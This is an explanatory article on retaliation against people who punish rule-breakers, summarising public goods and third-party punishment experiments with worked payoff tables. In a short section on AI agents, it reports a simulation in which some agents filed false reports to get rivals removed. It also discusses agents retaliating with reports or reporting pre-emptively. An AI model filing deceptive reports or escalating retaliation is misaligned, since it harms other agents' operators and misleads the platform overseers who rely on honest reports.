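# Counter-punishment and escalation when AI agents enforce norms

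## What is counter-punishment, and why would it matter for AI agents?

Counter-punishment, or retaliation, is punishment that a punished party inflicts on its punisher. Groups that keep rules without police or courts depend on members who will accept some loss to penalise rule-breakers, and fewer members may do so if rule-breakers can retaliate. Experimental economists have measured this effect in games played for real money. Retaliation may also matter for AI agents, programs that use a large language model to choose actions such as posting, trading or reporting. Agents working for different owners increasingly share platforms, and some can report or shut out others.

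Suppose three people, A, B and C, start with 50 points each. A takes 20 from B. C, who was not affected by the theft, spends 10 points to fine A 30. A then spends 10 to fine C 30. Nobody receives the fined points.

| | A (taker) | B (victim) | C (bystander) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| A takes 20 from B | 70 | 30 | 50 | 150 |
| C pays 10 to fine A 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 110 |
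| A pays 10 to cost C 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

If events stopped at the fine, the rule against taking would work fairly well, because A would have lost 10 points by breaking it. But after A's revenge, C has fewer points than either A or the victim, and would still have had 50 by ignoring the taking. If C thinks A will hit back with probability p, C expects to lose 10 + 30p points by fining A. That is 10 points if revenge is impossible, 25 at even odds and 40 if it is certain. So C may stay silent because it expects revenge, even if it has never suffered any, and A then keeps the 20 points.

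A's revenge is also odd, because it lowers A's score from 40 points to 30. A player who cared only about points and would never meet C again would not take revenge, nor would such a player have imposed C's fine, but real people do both. *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis, 2014) found that many players retaliate against a bystander who punishes them even when the game is played only once, and that bystanders punish much less under that threat.

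### The vocabulary

A norm is a shared rule about how members of a group should behave. A norm enforcer is a human or artificial agent that penalizes someone for breaking the rule, and the penalty is called a sanction. Fines are the easiest sanction to study, but blocks, removals, hostile reports and refusals to deal also count. During the 1984 British miners' strike, for example, mining communities expelled strike breakers from football teams, bands and choirs, according to a historian cited in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000).

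If B, the victim, had fined A, that would have been second-party punishment. C's fine is third-party punishment, which comes from someone the violation did not harm. Norms would not cover much behavior without it, because many violations, such as not voting or slacking off in a very large team, hurt nobody in particular.

A's reply is counter-punishment because it answers an earlier punishment. Punishment is antisocial when its target had followed the norm. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) made this measurable by counting a player's punishment as antisocial if the target had contributed as much as the punisher or more. A's punishment of C is both counter-punishment and antisocial, since C had broken no rule. If C had fined the wrong person, that person's reply would still be counter-punishment, but few people would call it antisocial.

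Higher-order punishment is punishment for failing to punish, or for how someone punished. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, give the examples of penalizing someone for letting a cheat go and for sanctioning a person who had cooperated. When punishment can itself be punished, people have more options. Engelmann and Nikiforakis list punishing those who failed to punish, punishing those who retaliated, and waiting to see what others do. A feud results when each sanction provokes another. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, cites vendettas in Italy and revived blood feuds in Albania.

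### The public goods game

Most of the evidence comes from one game, or from variants of it. Four players receive 20 tokens each. Each decides, at the same moment as the others and without talking, how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project. For every token in the project, all four players receive 0.4 tokens, whoever put it there. A player's earnings are therefore

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

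A player who gives one token gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The four players together receive 1.6, a gain of 0.6. If each player gives either all 20 tokens or none, the earnings are as follows.

| Players who give everything | Each giver earns | Each keeper earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |

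A player who switches from keeping to giving loses 12 tokens whatever the others do, while the group gains 12. Each player therefore does better by keeping, even though all four would end with 32 tokens each if everyone gave and only 20 if everyone kept. Economists call a player who keeps while the others give a free-rider.

Fehr and Gächter added a second stage, in which players saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point cut the target's first-stage earnings by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher one token, but ten points cost 30. If three players gave everything and one kept everything, one point from each giver, at a cost of one token each, would cut the free-rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, slightly less than the 32 each player would have earned under full cooperation.

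A selfish player wouldn't punish, because punishing costs tokens and, in a single round, brings nothing back. Other selfish players can foresee this, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter them and nobody contributes. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, the same reasoning applies to the last round, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first. Standard theory therefore predicts zero contributions whether or not punishment is available.

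### Two results on punishment without retaliation

Fehr and Gächter tested that prediction with 112 students in Zurich in 1996. "Partners" stayed in the same group of four for ten rounds, while "strangers" moved to a new random group every round. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the order varied between sessions.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
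|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of the partners contributed everything they had, while in the last round without it, 53 per cent of the same people contributed nothing. Players were punished more the further their contributions fell below their group's average. After 89 per cent of punishments among partners and 78 per cent among strangers, the punished player contributed more in the next round.

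The gain in earnings came later. Punishment destroys tokens belonging to both the punisher and the punished, so groups that could punish earned less at first than groups that could not. With punishment, partners earned more from the fourth round on, but strangers earned more only in the last two rounds.

Later work has supported the first half of this finding and complicated the second. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran the game with 7,100 participants under 360 conditions, varying group size, length, prices, visibility and other features. On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment. This was a much smaller increase than in Zurich, no doubt partly because these players already gave so much without punishment. Their measure of group earnings, on which 0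 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody does, fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on average. Punishment raised this measure by 43 per cent in some settings and cut it by 44 per cent in others. Whether the players could talk to each other was the best single predictor of the direction of the effect. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the team, warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) of "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings", and the gap may be even wider for software agents.

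In the public goods game, every punisher is also a victim of the free-rider. In a 2004 study that Kamei and colleagues call seminal, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people with no stake would also spend their own points to punish. In their third-party punishment game, player A has 100 points and may give up to 50 of them to player B, who has none and can do nothing. Player C, an observer, has 50 points and may spend them to reduce A's total by three points for each point spent. Before learning what A had done, C chose a response to every possible transfer. This method yields more data, but it may also reduce the anger that a real slight would cause.

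Of the 66 players, 22 played the role of C. At every transfer below half, roughly 60 per cent of the Cs paid to punish A. When A transferred nothing, C spent 14 points on average and A lost 42. A still ended up slightly better off than with an even split, keeping about 58 points instead of 50.

The two economists repeated the exercise with a cooperation norm. A and B each had 10 points to keep or send to the other, and the experimenter tripled whatever they sent. Of 24 outside observers, 46 per cent punished a player who kept the points while the partner sent theirs. Only 21 per cent punished when both players kept them, so the observers seem to have been enforcing something like "cooperate if your partner does".

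Fehr and Fischbacher also compared victims with outsiders directly. Victims spent 8.4 points on punishing a cheat, which took 25 points from the cheat, while outsiders spent about 3.1, which took 9. Cheating brought in 10 points, so a victim's punishment made it unprofitable, but a single outsider's did not quite. Victims may be motivated more by revenge than by any norm, so Fehr and Fischbacher regard the outsiders' smaller spending as cleaner evidence that people care about the rule itself. According to Kamei and colleagues, later experiments have also found third-party punishment among children, and have found that it is stronger when other people can see it.

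In all of these games, punished players cannot retaliate against whoever punished them. Fehr and Gächter's players learned how many points they had lost but not who had taken them, and the screen shuffled the order of the other players each round so that nobody could identify a punisher. In Fehr and Fischbacher's game, A could not act after C's move. Nikiforakis calls this one-sided punishment. When he let punished players punish back, the others punished less and contributions declined.

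There are signs of revenge even in the one-sided games. Some of Fehr and Gächter's players punished people who had contributed more than the average. One explanation given in a questionnaire afterwards was that punished players guessed the cooperators were responsible and retaliated in the next round, possibly punishing the wrong people. In a study of 1,120 students in 16 participant pools around the world, Herrmann and colleagues also found that the more punishment players had received in one round, the more they punished high contributors in the next.

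### When the enforcer is an AI agent

An AI agent can enforce a norm without feeling anger or having a view about justice. It only has to respond to another agent's violation by doing something that makes it harder for that agent to reach the goal its operator set. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulate this kind of enforcement in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. Agents compete for reward in a shared environment, and each agent's prompt states the norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Any agent can report another. A reported agent may be removed, after which it earns nothing. Some agents filed false reports to get rid of rivals.

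Sending a report can take very few resources compared with imposing C's fine. In the human experiments, participants had to pay to punish, which itself restrained them. The other restraint is fear of retaliation, and how much of that fear remains depends on the sanction.

Refusing to deal is the easiest sanction to return. An agent that stops buying from a supplier that cheated can expect the supplier to stop selling to it, and both lose the trade. A block is just as easy to return, but doing so does little harm, because the enforcer has already given up contact. A blocked agent that wants revenge has to find another way, such as reporting the enforcer to the platform or attacking it in a public post.

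Two agents can keep reporting each other for as long as both remain on the platform and the reported one knows, or can guess, who complained. A retaliatory report may be true, if the enforcer has also broken rules, or it may be false. Hiding the reporter's name helps less when there are only a few competitors, because the reported agent can easily guess who complained. If it guesses wrong, it retaliates against an agent that didn't report it, much as happened in Zurich.

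Removal is harder to retaliate against because the removed agent can no longer act and normally lacks permission to remove others. Its operator can still retaliate by complaining, sending in another agent, or going after the enforcer's operator. Removal also creates a danger when rivals can remove each other. In the simplest mechanism that Ye and Steinhardt test, any report immediately removes its target, so an agent that expects to be reported has a reason to file its own report first.

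The findings about humans only partly apply to AI agents. A person in C's position stops fining because losing 40 points hurts. An AI agent will keep fining for as long as its instructions, training and operator allow, which could make it a more consistent enforcer than any human bystander. But if the other agent is just as persistent, nothing in the table's payoffs would end the exchange after one round, and the people who deployed the two agents would bear the losses.

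## Does the threat of retaliation stop people from punishing?

In several laboratory experiments, the threat of retaliation made people punish less, and in some of these cooperation collapsed as a result. In others, people kept punishing but earned less. The standard design comes from Nikiforakis, who modified Fehr and Gächter's public goods game to let punished players punish back. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), he found that players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments and that cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders. Cooperation then broke down, and groups earned less than those that had no way to punish.

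### Contribute, punish, punish back

Each round had three stages. The first two, contributing and punishing, followed the Zurich rules, so each punishment point cut the target's first-stage earnings by 10 per cent. In the third stage, players who had received points learned how many had come from each of the others and could buy points against those people at similar prices. The round then ended, so the original punisher could not respond.

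Only punished players could act in the third stage, and only against whoever had punished them. Otherwise, players could have saved their punishment for the last stage, where nobody could respond to it. Players also received new identification numbers every round, so they could not easily carry a grudge into the next one. The design therefore tests the effect of a single reply and excludes other possibilities, such as punishing someone for failing to punish.

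Suppose three players each give all 20 of their tokens and one gives nothing. One of the givers pays two tokens to assign the free-rider two punishment points, and the free-rider assigns two points in return.

| | Free-rider | Punisher | Each other giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| After contributions | 44 | 24 | 24 |
| Punisher assigns 2 points | 35.2 | 22 | 24 |
| Free-rider answers with 2 points | 33.2 | 17.2 | 24 |

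Punishing costs the sender 2 tokens if the free-rider does not retaliate and 6.8 tokens if they do. The two givers who did not punish finish well ahead of the one who did, even though deductions are percentages, so each point takes 4.4 tokens from the free-rider and only 2.4 from a giver.

In the 2004 draft, 36 students played as strangers and 24 as partners. They all played ten rounds without punishment and ten with punishment and counter-punishment. Nikiforakis also ran two control sessions, one with strangers and one with partners, in which punished players could not punish back. Each control session had 12 students.

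| Average contribution, out of 20 | No punishment | Punishment with replies | Punishment without replies (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.59 | 3.77 | 10.4 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.78 | 3.08 | 9.25 |
| Partners, all rounds | 3.54 | 8.37 | 14.78 |
| Partners, last round | 0.07 | 2.71 | 12.5 |

The draft has strangers' contributions rising from 3.59 to 3.77, or 5 per cent, but one of these figures looks wrong. The three stranger sessions averaged 6.80, 2.47 and 5.83, which gives a mean of 5.03 and would make the rise about 40 per cent. Both 3.77 and 5.03 are far below the 10.4 in the control. The control groups were also more cooperative to begin with, giving 6.9 and 6.35 tokens on average even without punishment, so the gap between the last two columns probably overstates the harm done by counter-punishment.

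Among partners, punishment raised contributions in all six groups even when punished players could punish back. Contributions fell towards the end, and 54 per cent of players gave nothing in the last round. Strangers earned less than they had without punishment in nine of the ten rounds, and partners earned less in six.

Retaliation was fairly common and often at least as heavy as the original sanction. Strangers imposed 136 of a possible 1,080 sanctions, and the targets retaliated against 25 per cent of them. Of these retaliations, 55.3 per cent used as many points as the player had received and 13.1 per cent used more. Partners imposed 91 of a possible 720 sanctions, and the targets retaliated against 30 per cent of them. Of these retaliations, 40.7 per cent were heavier than the original sanction. Andrighetto and colleagues note that a 2006 study by Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman also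 found retaliation against about a quarter of punishments.

Players in both settings punished less often than those in Fehr and Gächter's Zurich experiment, although they had much more free-riding to punish. The partners who did punish were more severe, assigning 2.20 points on average compared with 1.71 in Zurich. Even so, only about 30 per cent of punished players raised their contribution in the next round, whereas the great majority did in Zurich. Nikiforakis suggests that punished players saw how few cooperators were willing to punish, expected cooperation to decay and saw no point in giving more.

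His records for individual partner groups fit this explanation to varying degrees. In one group, three players contributed all 20 tokens for most of the game, while the fourth never contributed more than 13. Over ten rounds, the three cooperators punished the fourth player only once in the second stage, with two points, and the fourth player retaliated with four. By the last round, all three were contributing nothing. We would expect this pattern if the threat of retaliation deterred punishment, but nobody asked these players why they held back, and they might just have been patient.

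Cooperation failed in another group even though there was little retaliation. One player sent out 25 sanctions totalling 77 points, by far the most in the experiment, and the group's members retaliated only twice in ten rounds. The worst free-rider still gave almost nothing after receiving 46 points of sanctions, and the punisher eventually gave less too. Fear of revenge can't explain this failure, because the punisher wasn't deterred from punishing.

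### What a chance of revenge adds to the price

Most later experiments use a simpler rule, under which one point costs the punisher 1 and takes 3 from the target. C fined A on the same terms in the three-person example, so the same sum applies. If the target answers with equal force with probability q, the expected cost of sending one point is

1 + 3q.

Dividing by 3 gives the cost of taking a single point from the target, which is 1/3 + q.

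| Chance of an equal reply (q) | Expected cost of one punishment point | Cost per point taken from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 6 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 4 | 1.75 | 0.58 |
| 1 in 2 | 2.50 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.33 |

This illustration gives a sense of scale, but it is not an estimate from any of the experiments. It assumes that replies always match the original punishment and that punishers care only about the average loss. Hopfensitz and Reuben (2009), in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, cite work by Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann showing that punishment in public goods games stops sustaining cooperation once it costs more than about half a point to remove one point from the target. In the illustration, a one-in-six chance of an equal reply reaches that limit, and the one-in-four rate that Nikiforakis observed exceeds it.

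The observed rate may also understate the threat, because it covers only sanctions that were imposed, and people presumably avoid punishing those who look most likely to retaliate. Nikiforakis points out that the problem gets worse as groups grow. Everyone in the group benefits when a free-rider starts to contribute, but only the punisher faces revenge, so each member of a larger group has more reason to leave the job to somebody else. An AI agent with a fixed enforcement budget could calculate this trade-off if it had a decent estimate of q, but it probably wouldn't have one early on.

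Hopfensitz and Reuben ran a two-person game in Amsterdam with 162 students, 136 of whom could punish. The first mover could send 50 points, which the experimenters multiplied by six. The second mover then returned 150 points (an equal split of the gain), 50 points or nothing. The first mover could then punish, at a cost of 1 point for every 4 removed, and the second mover could retaliate on the same terms. They continued in turns until one of them stopped or ran out of points. Each student played twice, with a different partner each time.

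About two-thirds of first movers who received less than an equal split punished, and 40 per cent of the players they punished retaliated. If each retaliation had matched the original punishment, punishers would have lost 0.65 points for each point they removed. They actually lost 0.399, compared with 0.250 without retaliation, because retaliators spent far fewer points than punishers had. In about a quarter of punishments, retaliation was impossible because the first mover had spent everything on punishing and left both players with nothing.

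With punishment available at that price, about 86 per cent of first movers sent their points in each game. Without it, 84.6 per cent did so in the first game but only 46.2 per cent in the second. First movers who had suffered revenge in the first game punished a low return in the second as often as those who had not, but that comparison rests on at most six players who had suffered revenge. Because punished players could always retaliate, the experiment can't show how many more people would have punished without that threat. It does show that punishment can sustain cooperation despite the threat, at least between two people when punishing costs little.

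### Why punished people strike back

Hopfensitz and Reuben asked players to rate their emotions before each decision. Players who had behaved selfishly still got angry when punished, but whether they retaliated depended on whether they also felt guilty. Of the punished players who felt little or no guilt, 65 per cent retaliated, compared with 15 per cent of those who felt guilty. Among the angry players, all of those without guilt retaliated and none of those with guilt did.

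Only 20 punished players had the chance to retaliate, so I would not trust the exact percentages, but the pattern is plausible. Players felt guilty because they had acted selfishly, and being punished did not make them feel guiltier. Enforcers therefore can't rely on punishment to produce the guilt that would keep its target from retaliating.

Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, looked for motives in what people said to each other. They recruited 336 students at the University of York for a 15-round game in groups of four decision-makers. In half the treatments each decision-maker was one person, and in the other half each was a team of three that chatted for a minute before every choice. Decision-makers gave up 1 point for every 3 they removed, whether punishing or counter-punishing.

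Contributions were somewhat higher when players could punish, but the difference was not statistically significant for individuals or for teams. Most punishment went to players who had contributed less than the group average. They lost 1.82 points to it on average, and the others lost 0.36.

Counter-punishment was much less selective. Those who had punished a low contributor lost an average of 1.87 points to it, and those who had punished someone else lost 2.63. That difference could easily be due to chance, so enforcing the norm gave punishers no reliable protection. Because low contributors were punished far more often than others, most counter-punishment must have fallen on people who were upholding the norm.

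Two coders then sorted the teams' chat messages by motive. When a team member suggested hitting back for an emotional reason, such as anger, the team assigned about 0.8 more counter-punishment points. The data do not fully support Kamei and Tabero's conclusion that emotion drives counter-punishment. The result comes from 69 decisions, and the team did not retaliate in 47 of them. The coders also agreed well enough to test only two motives, emotion and cost. They could not agree on when a team was retaliating to discourage future punishment, so that motive went untested. In the 2008 article, Nikiforakis found signs of both a desire to hit back and some strategic calculation.

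Teams whose chats mentioned holding back because of possible retaliation assigned about 0.2 fewer punishment points, but that difference could easily be chance. This is weaker support for a deterrent effect than the public goods results might suggest. However, every team that could punish also faced possible retaliation, so teams that didn't mention it may have had it in mind too. Kamei and Tabero had no treatment in which teams could punish without risking retaliation, so they could not measure how much cooperation the threat itself removed.

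### When cooperation survives

Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, suspected that punishment provokes revenge partly because laboratory players have to punish without explaining why. They put 192 students in Valencia into fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. In the middle ten rounds, players could punish and then punish again in a second stage. In some groups, players could attach a message to the first punishment, saying how much people should contribute and choosing one of three reasons, such as that everyone would be better off. In other groups, anyone who punished in the second stage had to write to the target. A third set of groups had both kinds of message. The researchers compared these groups with two from their 2013 study, which had no second punishment stage.

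| Average contribution in rounds 11–20, out of 20 | One punishment stage (2013 study) | Second punishment stage added |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 10.65 | 10.03 |
| Message with the first punishment | 14.46 | 15.03 |
| Message required in the second stage | – | 15.42 |
| Both kinds of message | – | 14.05 |

Messages raised contributions by 40 to 50 per cent compared with groups that had two punishment stages and no messages, and they also raised earnings. Adding the second punishment stage made no significant difference with or without messages, which appears to directly contradict Nikiforakis.

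I think the contradiction is smaller than it looks. Players in Valencia kept the same identification number throughout, so someone punished in one round knew whom to punish in the next. Even groups without a second stage therefore faced retaliation. Andrighetto and colleagues also think the fixed numbers probably explain why their results differ. If so, the contribution level of 10.65 already reflects the threat of retaliation, and adding a separate stage for revenge would not change much.

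Players punished about as much with messages as without, but there is some indication that they counter-punished less. The Valencia team thinks a stated reason makes punishment look like enforcement of a rule, while a fine without one can look like a personal attack. But the messages may have worked mainly by helping the group agree on how much to contribute. In about 70 per cent of the messages sent with the first punishment, players gave the reason that everyone would be better off, and in fewer than about 10 per cent they threatened consequences. Even in the second stage, where a message had to accompany any punishment, many players used it to ask for higher contributions.

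Punishment might also become worthwhile in a long enough game, because enforcers who establish cooperation early may need to punish less as the game goes on and so recover their early losses. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012), a working paper that became a journal article in 2015, tested this with 120 students in Melbourne, who played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. Some groups could not punish. Some had one punishment stage and new identification numbers every round, which made revenge nearly impossible. In the rest, numbers stayed the same and a new punishment stage opened whenever somebody had punished in the last one, so players could retaliate, delay or punish a retaliator.

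| | Average contribution, all rounds | Average earnings, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.17 | 22.67 |
| One punishment stage, no revenge | 13.54 | 27.69 |
| Open-ended punishment, revenge possible | 12.63 | 24.34 |

People contributed about as much under open-ended punishment as they did when revenge was impossible. But the threat of revenge seems to have wiped out the earnings gain from cooperation, because some players kept retaliating against each other and spending on punishment did not decline. In the second half of the game, groups with revenge-free punishment earned significantly more than groups without punishment, while groups with open-ended punishment did not. Each treatment had only ten groups, however, so the earnings gap between the two kinds of punishment (27.69 versus 24.34) could be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that punishment may fail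 to raise earnings than that revenge is the reason.

Results were worse in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2011), an earlier ten-round experiment by the same pair. Players punished much less when revenge could carry over from one round to the next, and both cooperation and earnings gradually declined. The length of the game may account for some of the difference, and so may the cost of punishing. A punishment point took 2 from its target in the earlier experiment and 3 in the later one, so removing a point in the earlier experiment cost the punisher 0.5 before any revenge. That is the limit in the illustration where punishment stops working, so any chance of retaliation pushed these players past it.

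### Do people punish outside the laboratory?

In all of these experiments, people can punish others by pressing a button, and researchers count how often they do. The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that this is weak evidence of how real groups keep order. In his reading of the ethnographic record, members of small societies seldom make a real sacrifice to punish free-riders on their own initiative. They gossip about free-riders, ridicule them or avoid them, and when a group does use force, its members usually act together, so each of them sacrifices little. If he is right, the retaliation experiments test how a threat affects a kind of punishment that rarely occurs outside the lab.

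Nikiforakis replied in a 2012 commentary that the rarity of costly punishment in small societies does not prove it is unimportant for cooperation. One good reason to agree is that a threat that works rarely has to be carried out, so an anthropologist may spend years in a well-behaved village without seeing a punishment. The deterrence calculation also offers a way to reconcile the two sides. If revenge is likely, people will avoid open, individual punishment and prefer methods that demand little of the punisher or are hard to trace, which are largely the methods Guala describes. But costly punishment would also be rare if it did not matter, so observation alone won't settle the question.

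*Norm enforcement in the city* (Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports a field experiment on how passengers in the main subway station in Athens reacted to violations of two norms. Some passengers punished the violators, but most did not, and they were substantially less likely to react to violations of the better-known norm. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite this experiment as evidence that fear of counter-punishment is an important deterrent to punishment, even between people who will never meet again.

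*Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2014) compared direct punishment, in which people confront a violator, with indirect punishment, in which they later withhold help. The researchers found clear evidence of both. People confronted violators less when they had the chance to withhold help. Other strangers did not reward those who confronted someone, so enforcers could not count on gratitude to make up for the risk of confronting a violator.

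The preference for withholding help is what one would expect if people fear retaliation. A violator can shout back at someone who confronts them but may not notice when a stranger declines to help, although a regular trading partner would. Withholding help also takes less effort, however, and the result doesn't separate the two explanations.

Two years later, the same three researchers found more direct signs of fear in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field* (2016). In the laboratory, people punish more as the violation gets worse. In the field, Balafoutas and colleagues found that people were no more likely to react to a serious violation than to a small one. Concern about counter-punishment did grow with severity, perhaps because someone who breaks a rule flagrantly also seems more likely to retaliate. On this account, the worst offenders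 escape because people are most afraid to confront them, which the researchers see as a reason for societies to set up formal institutions.

But fear can't be the whole explanation, because people did not withhold more help from serious violators either, and withholding help carries little risk of revenge.

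## Are third parties safer from retaliation than victims who punish?

Third parties who punish seem to face less retaliation than victims who punish, but they are still often punished in return. In an experiment in Abu Dhabi that compared the two directly, players retaliated against victims in 54.5 per cent of decisions and against third parties in 32.8 per cent. The usual explanation is that people see less self-interest in a third party's punishment, but a larger study from 2026 casts doubt on this explanation.

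The explanation depends on what the punished person believes about the punisher's reasons, which psychologists call motive attribution. Every punisher in the public goods game is also a victim, so a free-rider can attribute a fine to spite without accepting any blame. A bystander who lost nothing has no grievance, so the most obvious reason for the fine is to enforce the rule, and a person who believes that has less reason to retaliate.

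Impartiality could also make retaliation more likely. Mihok (2015), in *Intentions Matter*, points out that a punished person might see the bystander as paternalistic and meddling in somebody else's dispute. If so, people would resent a stranger's fine more than a victim's.

### Bystanders do face revenge

In the one-shot game that Balafoutas and colleagues published in 2014, one player starts with more money than another and may take some of the poorer player's share, and the poorer player cannot respond. A third player can pay to punish the taker. In one version, the taker can then retaliate by removing a lottery ticket from the third player. Mihok puts the share willing to do so at 35 per cent.

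Players behaved just as selfishly with this threat as without it, even though it made third parties punish much less, which one would expect to increase taking. Balafoutas and colleagues call this puzzling.

One possible explanation is that a single bystander's punishment was already too weak to deter anyone. In Fehr and Fischbacher's game, selfish players still earned slightly more after the average fine than they would have by splitting evenly. If the threat of a fine doesn't make selfishness unprofitable, weakening that threat changes little. Or takers may not have foreseen that bystanders would be afraid to punish, and a single round gave them no chance to find out.

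If the punishment was too weak to deter taking anyway, retaliation did no damage to the rule in this game. But if takers hadn't noticed that bystanders feared retaliation, taking would probably have risen in later rounds, much as contributions fell in Nikiforakis's repeated games.

### Victims and bystanders compared

As an undergraduate, Mihok ran the Abu Dhabi experiment with 96 students in February 2015. *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment* (Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis, 2023) analyzes it more fully. The two papers have the same numbers of players and the same main regression estimates, so they count as one piece of evidence.

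Each student began with 30 units. Half of the students, 48 in all, could take 0, 5 or 10 units from a partner. A punisher then received 5 extra units and could either keep them or spend all 5 to cut the taker's earnings by any amount from 10 to 100 per cent. Finally, the taker received 5 units and could keep them or cut the punisher's earnings on the same terms.

In one version, the punisher was the taker's partner, who might have just lost money to the taker. In the other, the punisher belonged to a different pair, and the taker could not have taken anything from them. Takers committed to a response for each of the 11 possible levels of punishment, from 0 to 100 per cent, before learning what the punisher had done.

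| | Partner punishes | Third party punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Players who could retaliate | 20 | 28 |
| Never retaliated, whatever the punishment | 25% | 60% |
| Retaliated more as punishment grew | 60% | 29% |
| Always destroyed all the punisher's earnings | 15% | 11% |
| Share of all decisions that included retaliation | 54.5% | 32.8% |

Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis found that second-party punishment was 66.3 per cent more likely than third-party punishment to provoke retaliation. Retaliation also cost victims who punished 64.6 per cent more than it cost third parties.

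Most of the difference was in how often takers retaliated, since those who did were about equally harsh towards victims and third parties. The difference was also concentrated in heavy punishments, which took more than half of the taker's earnings. According to Mihok, victims who punished this heavily were 32 to 40 percentage points more likely than third parties to suffer revenge. For every 10 percentage points added to the punishment, takers cut the punisher's earnings by another 7.7 points on average if the punisher was a victim, and by 2.9 points if the punisher was a third party.

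Only 48 people made these choices, and the statistical support is uneven. The difference in how many players never retaliated is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). But in a simpler test, where Mihok treated each player's average as one observation, the overall difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.13), and the difference for heavy punishments just missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.058).

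Victims seemed to face more retaliation than third parties even when the taker had taken nothing and the partner had no wrong to avenge. That difference could easily be chance, but Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis acknowledge that it is not what their hypothesis predicts.

The comparison may also understate how much impartiality protects punishers from retaliation. The third party came from a pair in which someone else could take from them, so takers might have suspected that the third party was punishing out of anger about a different theft. Mihok chose this arrangement so that third parties and victims would have similar amounts of money when deciding whether to punish, and concedes that it made the third party less than perfectly impartial.

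Third parties in Abu Dhabi did not punish more than victims, even though they ran less risk of retaliation. Half of the victims and 46 per cent of third parties never punished. Punishers may not have realized that third parties were safer, or victims may have been angry enough to accept the risk. All the punishers faced possible retaliation, so the experiment can't show how much the threat held either group back.

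Third parties also faced a fairly high risk of retaliation. In the earlier illustration, a one-in-six chance of retaliation equal to the punishment made punishing too expensive to sustain cooperation. The retaliation rate for third parties in Abu Dhabi was about one in three, close to the 35 per cent in the game by Balafoutas and colleagues. The comparison with the illustration is rough because retaliation did not always match the punishment.

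### Did punished people really see different motives?

The Abu Dhabi experiment varied who punished but not what the taker believed about the punisher's reasons, so the evidence about motives comes from separate surveys. In one, respondents imagined taking $10 from someone and losing $20 as punishment, once imposed by that person and once by a stranger who had watched. They said which punishment seemed more biased. A second survey paid people for guessing the most common answers in the first. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis found that people considered the victim's punishment substantially more likely than the stranger's to come from ulterior motives, such as personal revenge.

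Twardawski, Mischkowski and Hechler (2026) tested this question in *Severity over source* with people who had actually been caught stealing. In this registered report, they set their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Participants could take up to 15 points from another player. The victim had a 45 per cent chance of detecting the theft, an uninvolved observer had the same chance, and otherwise nobody noticed. Whoever detected it could spend up to 7 points on punishment, and each point spent took 3 from the thief.

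The analysis covered 174 thieves, 96 of whom faced their victim and 78 an observer. They rated on a six-point scale how much they agreed with statements that the punisher had acted out of goodwill (such as wanting to promote harmony in the group), hostility (such as wanting to make the thief feel bad), or self-interest (such as wanting to feel powerful or gain a better reputation). They then reported their feelings and divided money between themselves and a stranger.

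The table gives the estimated effects, in standard deviations, of facing an observer instead of a victim and of receiving harsher punishment. An asterisk marks effects that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| What the thief reported or did | Observer instead of victim | Punishment one standard deviation harsher |
|---|---|---|
| Saw goodwill in the punisher | +0.15 | +0.06 |
| Saw hostility | −0.01 | +0.64* |
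| Saw a wish for power or self-esteem | −0.01 | +0.44* |
| Saw a concern for reputation | +0.45* | 0.00 |
| Felt bad | +0.34* | +0.46* |
| Was willing to reconcile | −0.16 | −0.45* |
| Was generous to a stranger | −0.40* | −0.16* |

Twardawski and colleagues expected thieves to see more goodwill in observers who punished them and more hostility in victims who did, but found neither difference. Their sample was large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a fairly small effect. The only clear difference in perceived motives was that thieves thought observers cared more than victims about their own reputation. Harsh punishment made thieves see hostility whether an observer or a victim imposed it.

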